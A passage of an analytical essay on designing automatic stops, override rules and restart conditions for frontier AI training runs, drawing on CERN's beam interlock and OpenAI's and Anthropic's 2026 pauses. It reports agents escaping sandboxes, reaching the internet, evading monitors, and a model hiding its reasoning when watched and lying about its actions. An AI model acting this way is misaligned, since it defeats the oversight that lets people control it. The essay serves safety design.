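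Those rules are necessary because software fails when someone changes it or when a situation arises that its programmers didn't foresee, rather than by wearing out like a valve. For a training cluster, λ is therefore mostly a guess about how often a change to the cluster breaks the stop without anyone noticing. In a laboratory that changes its code daily, 0.1 times a year looks optimistic. If it happened once a year, even monthly tests would leave a single channel with a failure probability of about 4%.

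OpenAI's September failure is only one case, but a stop with a 1% chance of failing would have been unlikely to fail in that incident. OpenAI's automatic stop was probably much less reliable than that, unless it had already worked many times without the public hearing of it. OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, but CIOL notes that the company has not published independent measurements of Control Room's performance or the number of jobs it has terminated.

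### Spurious trips, proof tests and independence

Engineers call each activation of an interlock a trip, and a spurious trip is one without a real cause. Suppose each channel produces two spurious signals a year, each lasts a day before staff fix it, and 10% have causes that affect all channels at once. One channel would then stop the run falsely twice a year. Two channels, either of which can stop the run, would cause 3.8 false stops a year. Two-out-of-three voting would cut this to about one every four years, because a second channel would also have to give a false signal, either within the same day or from the same cause.

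Voting is therefore mainly a way to avoid false stops without losing much safety. In a training run, it may not be worthwhile at every point. A false stop at a saved state only leaves the cluster idle for a little while, whereas a false shutdown of a refinery can be expensive and dangerous in itself. Two channels, either of which can stop the run, would be slightly safer and simpler if the laboratory can tolerate a few more interruptions. Voting makes more sense for uncertain signals, such as a reviewer model's assessment of a transcript, than for a direct sign of an internet connection.

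A proof test checks whether the whole interlock still works. For a cluster, staff could replay the network traffic of a simulated break-out and see whether the chips actually stop. Testing only the decision logic isn't enough. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg*, a white paper from a maker of industrial control systems, splits the failure probability into a part that tests detect and a part they miss:

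Failure on demand ≈ (C × λT ÷ 2) + ((1 − C) × λL ÷ 2)

C is the share of dangerous failures that the test can find, and L is the lifetime of the system. With 0.1 failures a year, monthly tests that find 90% of faults and a five-year life, the terms are 0.375% and 2.5%. The total, 2.9%, is about seven times the 0.42% for a test that finds every fault. Testing a stop only on a small dummy job could miss faults in the same way, because a job with thousands of processes may respond differently. The laboratory should test the stop on a large run, just after the run saves its state so that little work is lost.

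Independence reduces the shared causes of failure. The research team wants the run to continue and often changes the code, so it shouldn't maintain the interlock or be able to switch it off. A separate team could own the interlock's software and keys and carry out the tests. For similar reasons, IEC 61511 calls for separating a plant's safety system from its ordinary controls. Two channels are not independent if they rely on the same login service or the same engineer's account.

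For AI training, the interlock also has to be independent of the agents. In July the agents got into shared research infrastructure, so they could have reached a stop system on the same machines. If an agent can disable one channel, it can probably disable a copy of that channel too. The reliability formulas don't cover deliberate sabotage, and the only way to estimate that risk is to have skilled testers attack the interlock.

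### The beam interlock at CERN

One of the best documented interlocks protects the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometre underground ring at the European physics laboratory CERN. Each of its two proton beams is designed to store about 360 megajoules, enough to melt roughly half a tonne of copper. At full energy, about 0.005% of one beam can damage any equipment it hits. Protons circle the ring in about 90 millionths of a second, far too fast for an operator to intervene.

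*The CERN Beam Interlock System* (Puccio, Castañeda Serra and colleagues) describes a system in which about 20 subsystems, such as magnet controls and beam monitors, send signals to 17 controllers around the ring. Each controller takes up to 14 signals, and each signal means that the equipment behind it is ready for beam. If any signal disappears, the controller withdraws its local permit. A separate system then steers the beam out of the ring into a graphite block that can absorb it.

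The permit is a signal that has to keep arriving. A generator sends light pulses at a fixed frequency through optical fibres around the ring, and each controller passes them on only while all its inputs are present. *Evaluation of an SFP Based Test Loop* (Secondo, Galilée and colleagues) gives the frequencies as 9.375 MHz for one channel and 8.375 MHz for the other. A broken fibre or dead controller interrupts the signal, which triggers the beam dump. A constant light would be less safe, because a transmitter stuck on would look like permission.

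Each beam has two of these permit loops, running in opposite directions, so a fault signal always reaches the dump system by the shorter route. A controller needs about 20 microseconds to change its local permit after an input changes. CERN specified that the whole interlock should pass on a fault signal within 100 microseconds. The fastest monitors need about 40 microseconds to detect a problem, the dump may have to wait up to 90 for a gap in the beam, and removing the beam takes another 90. Including the interlock's 100 microseconds, the total is about a third of a millisecond.

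Control Room's 35 seconds is about 100,000 times longer than CERN's response time, but CERN needs a much faster stop. A beam can wreck equipment within a few turns of the ring, while OpenAI's agents took more than 30 hours to get from their sandbox to Hugging Face's systems. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitors took up to 15 minutes to raise an alert, so shortening the last 35 seconds would have made little difference. A training cluster needs an interlock that is much faster than its agents, and for now detection is slower than the stop itself.

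The collider's designers accepted many false stops to avoid a missed one. Puccio and colleagues report predicted probabilities of 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour for a false dump and 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for a missed dump. At 400 ten-hour fills a year, that is about 3.6 false dumps a year and one missed dump in roughly 76,000 years. These figures come from an analysis of how each component might fail, and operating experience could never confirm the figure for missed dumps.

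The operating record is good, though limited. By 2010, a few months after the LHC restarted, the system had handled about 1,000 emergency dumps, and its only failures were in backup power supplies. Secondo and colleagues later ran a second loop with newer optical parts alongside the original, and it registered all 1,832 dump events between July 2017 and October 2018. By the rule of three, this gives 95% confidence that the new loop misses fewer than about 0.16% of dump requests.

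Ageing has mainly threatened the collider's availability, because deteriorating fibres and electronics make the permit signal harder to read and may cause unnecessary beam dumps. But Secondo and colleagues also describe a flaw in using the loss of the signal to trigger a dump. When the signal cuts out, the older optical parts can briefly oscillate, possibly at the permit frequency. Their test loop therefore sends a different, much lower frequency to mean "dump". A training cluster could likewise send an explicit stop command as well as letting the permission expire.

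#### Which inputs operators may mask

Operators sometimes need to run the collider while part of its protection is unavailable, especially during setup. They can then mask an input, which makes the controller ignore it, but the half of the inputs that are critical cannot be masked.

A mask also works only while a signal called the Safe Beam Flag is true. CERN derives the flag from the beam's energy and intensity, and it is true only when losing the entire beam would cause no damage. If operators raise the intensity beyond that point, the flag turns false and the masks stop working, so nobody has to remember to remove them. *Interlocking strategy* (Wenninger, 2005) adds that software can't change which inputs operators may mask. A later CERN specification renames the signal the Set-up Beam Flag.

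A laboratory could copy this rule. Engineers debugging a small model without tools could mask the alarm for unusual behaviour, but never the one for internet access. The mask would lapse as soon as the job loaded a frontier model or gained tools. The flag is the weak point, because nobody can calculate which models are too weak to cause harm as precisely as physicists can calculate how much beam will damage a magnet. The laboratory should base the flag on facts that software can check, such as the model's identity and its tools, and allow masking only in narrowly defined cases.

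CERN also checks the interlock before every fill, monitors it during operation and analyses its response after every emergency dump. The beam can't return until that analysis is complete. Engineers built the critical parts entirely in hardware, with two redundant logic devices that different people programmed from the same specification. A cluster's interlock will need more software than that, but the same practices would help. The main difference is that a model in training may look for ways around the interlock.

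### A duty to pause or an automatic trip

Unlike CERN's interlock, OpenAI's 30-minute alert rule relies on people to carry out the stop. According to OpenAI's August announcement, staff who can't dismiss a top-priority alarm in time are "expected to pause the activity".

The August announcement doesn't describe a machine that halts training after half an hour, and it doesn't explain what happens if nobody answers the page. Press reports made the rule sound firmer. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* described the responders as "required" to pause, and Fortune wrote that the procedures call for them to do so immediately. A reader could easily conclude from these reports that the stop is automatic.

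The rule still has a sensible default, which is to stop when there is doubt. People can also use context that a program lacks, such as knowing that a colleague is running a planned test. This matters because most alarms are likely to be false.

But relying on people to stop a run has weaknesses that clearer wording can't fix. The responders may be asleep or tired of false alarms. Those paged include the research team, which may lose days of work if the run stops and so has a reason to let it continue.

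In the September incident, the automatic stop failed, and the manual stop came about two hours later than the August rule would suggest. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the human response more favourably, as a quick start that let the team investigate while the run was still under way. But when an agent has already reached the internet, continuing the run is a risk to justify rather than a benefit. The manual stop did eventually work, which is a good reason to keep a human backup.

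Responders in September may have assumed that the machine had already stopped the run. This is a predictable problem when people and machines share a task, so an automatic stop should report whether model output has actually stopped, and page staff again within a minute or two if it hasn't.

Since August, OpenAI has moved towards automatic trips with Control Room and its automatic stop for jobs that reach the internet. Less clear-cut alerts still seem to go mainly to people.

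That division looks right, but an uncertain alarm could also start a 30-minute countdown, after which the machine pauses the run unless someone has cleared the alarm. Staff could still use their judgment, but an unanswered page would lead to a pause. If the laboratory has ten false alarms a day and staff clear 95% of them in time, the countdown would pause training about once every two days, which is probably too often. If a second automatic check first removed 99% of the false alarms, this would happen about once every 200 days.

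Budget limits need no countdown, because checking whether a total has reached 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP requires no context. A clear breach shouldn't have one either, since 30 minutes is too long to wait. For other alarms, the value of a countdown depends largely on who may cancel it. If the team that wants the run to finish can cancel it alone, the interlock adds little to the duty that OpenAI's staff already have.

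## Who approves a run, an overrun or an override

Besides deciding who may cancel a countdown, a laboratory has to decide who may approve a hazardous run before training starts. It also has to decide who may grant an override, which is an authorised decision to exceed a limit or disable a protection. A team needs an override to exceed its budget (an overrun) or to work with an interlock switched off.

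### A review procedure

The procedure below is a proposal for the example laboratory and doesn't describe any developer's practice, although parts of it resemble guidelines OpenAI has published.

| Step | Document | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Run request: the model, its tools, the training environments, the compute needed and the purpose | Research lead |
| Hazard classification | Classification sheet: the type of run, its estimated hazard rate and its charge to the budget | Risk analyst outside the research team |
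| Independent challenge | Challenge memo: the best reasons not to do the run, with any dissents from staff | Reviewer who reports to neither the research lead nor the analyst |
| Decision | Decision record: the outcome, the reasons and the name of the person who accepts the remaining risk | Head of safety and an executive outside research |
| Conditions | Run permit: limits that the cluster's software can check | Team that owns the interlock |
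| Review points | Review note: compute used, alarms and changes in the agents' behaviour | Safety officer on duty |
| Closing report | Comparison of the forecast with what happened, including near misses and overrides | Research lead and risk analyst |

Suppose run A has finished and the team requests run B, which needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the central estimate of the hazard rate, the analyst counts 6 × 10⁻⁴ against the quarter's tolerance, which is exactly what remains. The reviewer then challenges that figure. Averaging over the experts' doubts triples the hazard rate and gives 1.8 × 10⁻³ for run B alone, more than the tolerance for the whole quarter. The decision-makers would have to refuse the run, ask for more tests or explain in writing why they accept the lower figure.

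An approved run gets a permit that lists the model, the tools, the compute limit and the monitors that must be working. A job that loads a different model or adds a tool no longer matches its permit, so the scheduler won't run it without a new request.

The permit could also cover only 10²⁴ FLOP at a time, which is about seven hours of training. The safety officer would then have to sign two review notes before run B could finish. If nobody signed, the run would pause at its next saved state.

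The closing report is a check on the classification. At the estimated rate, run B should produce about 0.6 serious escape attempts. If the monitors recorded four, the estimate would almost certainly be too low, because at that rate only about one run in 300 would produce four or more.

A full review might take a week or two for a run that lasts less than a day. That delay seems acceptable for three planned runs a quarter, but reviewing every small experiment this way would be far too slow.

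### What a safety case for training must argue

The research team would support its request with a safety case. OpenAI published guidelines for these in late September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover RL training but not later use of the model, and rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring.

Those topics match the stages in the example laboratory's hazard rate. Whoever writes the case for run B has to argue that agents will seldom try to escape, that the cluster's isolation will stop all but one in 50 attempts, and that staff and software will catch all but one in 20 of the agents that get through.

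To make attempts rarer, OpenAI recommends having both agents and people check training data, and adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit their environments. Developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of recognition that block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning could learn to hide its intentions from monitors.

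Testers should check containment by using partly trained frontier models to attack the sandbox, the infrastructure around it and every service the model can reach. Monitoring should miss very few misaligned actions, page someone on call and automatically pause the affected run. OpenAI also suggests keeping transcripts in write-once storage, so nobody can alter them before an investigation.

OpenAI describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. Counting failed attempts matters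 because they are the main evidence for how often agents try to escape.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI researchers and developers have borrowed safety cases from other industries. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965. In safety engineering, a case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system goes out of service. Most work on frontier AI instead focuses on whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and relies on tests having found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that testing for bird strikes is only one step.

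They warn that a badly made case becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They recommend basing each case on a hazard log, which tracks every known danger and can list the person assigned to reduce it. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. They also object to writing separate cases for separate stages of development, because the stages affect one another.

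OpenAI's guidelines came out about six months later and partly answer this criticism because they apply before and during training. But they separate training from deployment. A model could learn a bad behavior in RL that does harm only when employees start using the model, and the training and deployment teams might each assume the other's case covers the problem. The example laboratory could avoid this by keeping one hazard log for the model's whole life.

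The critique is a little too sweeping. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the works Feakins and colleagues criticize, says developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Feakins and colleagues also base their argument on practice in other industries and a worked diagram, neither of which is evidence that their approach would prevent accidents in AI training.

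They discuss another objection, from Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. He has a point, because a team that argues for its own run will tend to look for reasons why the run is safe. The procedure above therefore gives someone else the job of arguing against the run.

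### The developers' decision bodies

Under OpenAI's September guidelines, the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist should approve a training run. The guidelines also call for dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that a run has gone wrong and explain why.

If all three people must agree, requiring the research lead's signature does no harm, because the lead can block a run but can't authorise one alone. But the Chief Scientist is also responsible for research progress, so the independent check depends mostly on the Head of Safety. thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff, so that the vetoes don't all belong to one level of management.

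OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a different decision process for dangerous capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

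Managers therefore make the final decision. The framework mostly covers release, and it requires safeguards during development only when a model reaches the highest capability level, Critical. The board committee looks more independent than the advisory group. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a 2025 article, reports that Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter chairs the committee and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has left it. The advisory group consists of OpenAI staff, whom the framework did not name.

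In November 2026 OpenAI added that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another before release. The company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear when they must be. OpenAI has also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage. Specialists spread across the company may understand each run better but may be less independent of the people who want it.

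*All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a 2025 comparison, describes an earlier Anthropic policy that sent high-risk cases to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the directors. Version 3 replaced that policy in February 2026, the same month Anthropic rolled back its promise to pause. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. This is weaker than the old promise because people with a great deal invested in continuing would have to change their minds. thezvi also finds no explanation of how Amodei would notice he was wrong.

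Under Google DeepMind's framework, as the same comparison quotes it, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve a response plan after a model reaches an alert threshold. The framework gives three internal Google councils as examples but doesn't specify which of them would decide.

These bodies mostly respond to what a model can do, whereas under a compute budget someone has to approve each hazardous run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI did something close to this after the July attack, when it assessed paused workloads one at a time before letting them resume.

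### What embedded evaluators can see and block

An outsider could check whether a laboratory follows its own procedure. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 Anthropic and Altman promised embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's.

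The access they have given so far varies a lot. The table's terms for Anthropic come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Its terms for OpenAI come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and from announcements by two of the evaluators, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

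| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly resist control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
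| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to the promise. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction. Other evaluators there have less independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other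 significant business with the company they assess.

OpenAI's terms for assessors fall further short. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

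Earlier reviews were also limited. When METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents with worse judgment than their own, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

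thezvi notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. For a compute budget, this is the most serious gap. An evaluator who studies only the models' behaviour might never learn that a team had relabelled a run or that a manager had signed an override.

An evaluator can check a compute budget without seeing a company's model designs, which the company has good reason to keep from competitors. Job labels, chip-hours, permits, alarm records and override forms would be enough for most checks, and they reveal little about how a model works.

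Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints the company's statement that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and were not fired for raising concerns. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the researchers dispute this account and had been pushing for more cooperation on safety across the industry. Whichever side is right, other employees may now be more cautious about writing a dissent or speaking to an assessor.

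None of the published terms appears to let an evaluator block a run. A full veto would be hard to justify for an outsider who doesn't bear the consequences of a refusal, but a power to delay would be more reasonable. For example, an evaluator could hold a run at its next review point for up to 48 hours while the board's safety committee considered the objection. The example laboratory has more than enough spare time in a quarter for a few such delays.

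### Rules for overrides

No developer appears to have published rules for overriding an automatic stop in training. The example laboratory could adopt these:

- **Two signatories.** Neither belongs to the team that wants the run. The interlock accepts an override only with both digital signatures, and the keys stay on physical devices that agents in the cluster can't reach.
- **A time limit.** The form gives an end time and either the amount of extra compute or the exact protection that will be off.
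- **Compensating measures.** The signatories state what will reduce the risk in the meantime, such as removing some of the agents' tools or having a person watch the network logs.
- **Automatic expiry.** The interlock returns to its normal settings at the end time without anyone having to act. An extension needs new signatures, and a second extension needs the approval of the board's safety committee.
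- **A report to the board.** The committee hears of each override within a day. It also gets a quarterly count of requests and refusals, because 20 approvals out of 20 requests would suggest that the limit means little.

Some protections, such as the alarm for internet access, should have no override at all.

In the earlier example of a 10% overrun, run B stopped when it was 85% complete. Finishing it would take another 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about three and a half hours on the whole cluster. At the central estimate, this would add 10⁻⁴ to the quarter's risk, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10⁻³. If the team removed enough tools to halve the hazard rate, the overrun would add only 5 × 10⁻⁵. The total would still be above the tolerance, so the signatories would knowingly accept more risk than the laboratory had planned. A single overrun like this may be reasonable, but a laboratory that needs one every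 quarter should plan smaller runs or seek a higher limit, which requires different evidence.

These rules can be strict because a training run almost never has to continue. If the second signatory is asleep, the run can wait at its saved state until morning. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, leaving all 100,000 chips idle for eight hours would cost $1.6 million, though other jobs could use many of them. That cost is small compared with the harm from a serious break-out, but it is large enough to tempt a manager to bypass the rules.

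### Whether managers will always sign

Requiring two signatures adds little protection if both people will sign anything. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has resigned and argues that the company moves from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reports. In response to Robinson, OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

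Adding signatories helps less when they are all under the same pressure. Suppose each of three people would approve an unsafe run one time in five. If they judge independently, all three will approve only 0.8% of unsafe runs. But if a launch deadline makes all three sign regardless in one case out of ten, they will approve about 11%. A shared fault can disable several interlock channels in the same way. The signatories should therefore have different bosses, and their pay shouldn't depend on the launch.

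Managers do sometimes refuse. In August OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was sometimes dishonest about its actions and went beyond what users had authorised. But the hold followed a public scandal, and thezvi reports that Altman treated the cancellation as a normal product decision about a model that wouldn't have been good for users. Neither case is strong evidence that managers would refuse a profitable run that had caused no trouble.

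Directors may be better placed to refuse. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, explains that OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware oblige its directors to consider only the company's mission when making safety decisions. It would therefore make sense to send large or repeated overrides to the board. Directors still depend on what managers tell them, so an evaluator should be able to see the override forms.

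Amodei thinks competition can also encourage safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in it. Recruits can only reward practices they can see, so this would work for overrides only if a company published its override rules and how often it used them. Amodei also accepts that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

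An automatic stop still prevents a run from exceeding its budget simply because nobody intervenes. To let the run continue, two named people have to write down that they accept more risk than their own company allows, and a court might later read what they wrote. Some managers under pressure would sign anyway, but probably not all of them.

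## Restarting after a stop and raising a limit

After an interlock stops a run, the team will want to carry on. The permission it needs depends on why the run stopped.

| Decision | When it applies | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | The alarm was false | Records that the agents can't influence, such as network logs, show that the suspected event never happened, and staff know what set off the alarm |
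| Resume | The fault was real | Staff have found the cause and repaired it, and can't reproduce the fault in tests |
| Raise the limit | The run has used up its allowance, or the team wants a larger one | New tests show that the hazard rate has fallen, or the people responsible decide to accept more risk |

Most alarms will be false, so a reset has to be quick. But staff may find no sign of a break-out because an agent hid it. If they can't explain an alarm within, say, a day, the laboratory should treat it as a real fault. The session monitor that OpenAI described in July 2026 lets the user continue after a false trigger. That seems fine for a single session, but the team that wants a training run to finish shouldn't be the one to decide that its alarm was false.

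If agents earned high scores before the stop by getting around a barrier, the training program may already have adjusted the weights to make that behaviour more common. Repairing the barrier before resuming doesn't undo this. The laboratory should go back to a checkpoint saved before the behaviour first appeared, which may be hours before the alarm, and discard the attempts made since.

When OpenAI restored access to the long-running model it had paused before the July disclosure, it tested new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. One of these was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed.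 Replay is a good check on a known fault, but the model doesn't repeat the same action every time, and the test can't reveal a new kind of failure.

A run that has used up its allowance hasn't gone wrong, so nothing needs repair. The example laboratory can double its allowance without accepting more risk only if its hazard rate halves. Testers could support a claim that it has halved with 300 failed escape attempts instead of 150, which would put the isolation's failure rate below one in 100 with 95% confidence. A few more training runs without an accident would be very weak evidence that the rate had halved.

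### Writing the condition before the stop

Before a run stops, the laboratory should write down what would justify restarting it. At the earlier assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, so a team that has just fixed two bugs will be tempted to decide that those fixes are enough. Setting the conditions in advance also lets an outsider check whether the laboratory met them.

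A detailed restart condition may not fit the fault that occurs, because nobody can foresee every fault. The run permit can instead require staff to find the cause, pass a test and get a signature from someone outside the team. A reviewer could then choose the exact test within a day of the stop, before anyone has seen results.

### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's summer pause consisted of several stops with different conditions. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided job by job which other work could resume. RL training on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. Fortune reports that work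 on customer products and some other research continued.

OpenAI set the clearest condition for restarting in the case of Astra, the model it thought might have critical cyber capabilities. In August it announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its strengthened security controls, so each team knew when the pause began what its job had to satisfy to restart. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the new environments first.

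The condition for the largest planned RL run was vaguer. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it would use smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the run ten days later. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), new safety and security requirements were in place by then, and the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

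In tests modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra's result is less reassuring than it looks. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that in safety tests Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

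OpenAI itself judged whether it had met its conditions. METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher inside the company from 21 July to 11 August. They assessed the monitoring system as of 21 July or earlier, not the expanded version that OpenAI relied on for the restart. They found a flaw that agents could have used to avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

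### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model reached the internet despite the new network controls. The August condition required controls to be in place. This incident suggests it should also have required a determined attempt to defeat them.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in September that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, a condition that leaves almost everything to the company's judgment. But before restarting, OpenAI carried out the kind of test that the August condition lacked. It had teams of AI agents attack the research environment, and they escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across isolation barriers. They exploited mistakes in OpenAI's own services and unknown flaws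 in open-source software. The exercise also revealed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. Its developers had corrected the code in February without realising it was a security problem, and had not released a new version.

OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened its network, monitoring and shutdown systems. On 1 October it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit, or easy to exploit but visible to the monitors.

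It is unclear whether OpenAI found the cause of the escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error, while the Russian website The Geek, a weaker source, reports that the company couldn't establish the exact route. If the route was unknown, OpenAI couldn't confirm a repair by replaying the escape, and a broad attack exercise was probably the best substitute.

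OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened, so outsiders could not question the evidence beforehand. The company later wrote that the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It uses this to argue for shared standards. Restart conditions would be a good place to begin, since companies could publish them without revealing how their models work.

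### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments and suspended some pre-release cyber tests, according to Hindustan Times (2026), which based its account on the company's share-offering filing. Four of Anthropic's models had reached outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, because a testing partner had left internet access on by mistake. The newspaper's account doesn't mention a condition for resuming or an outside check. METR was inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so it may have been able to see whether the environments stayed off, but its best-known finding from that visit is about how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

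Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model, rather than stopping a run, from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said publicly that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller research projects continue. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company has held back the general release of new advanced models, although it recently updated its Mythos and Fable models.

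Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 extra employees to safety and security work. The company has also set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. None of these substantial efforts is a condition for restarting. The closest is Amodei's promise, quoted in Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. Anthropic would make that judgment itself, and it has not published a test that its progress could fail.

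Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. This is a serious weakness because a company could announce a delay it had always expected, perhaps while waiting for new chips. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but outsiders can't rule it out.

In its share-offering filing on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic disclosed that it had "recently" delayed pretraining by more than a month and warned investors that such delays could cost it revenue. Tech Trenches accepts that a delay probably did happen, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the filing gives outsiders no dates to check and no standard for restarting. It also gives protection against theft of the model's weights as the reason for the delay, whereas the essay adds better alignment, so an investor reading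 the filing would have had little reason to expect Anthropic to wait for alignment results.

Companies could fix much of this with little effort. Before a delay, a company could give its embedded evaluators the original schedule and the restart condition, then let them report publicly whether it had kept to both. The evaluators would also need the cluster's job logs.

### A staged restart for run C

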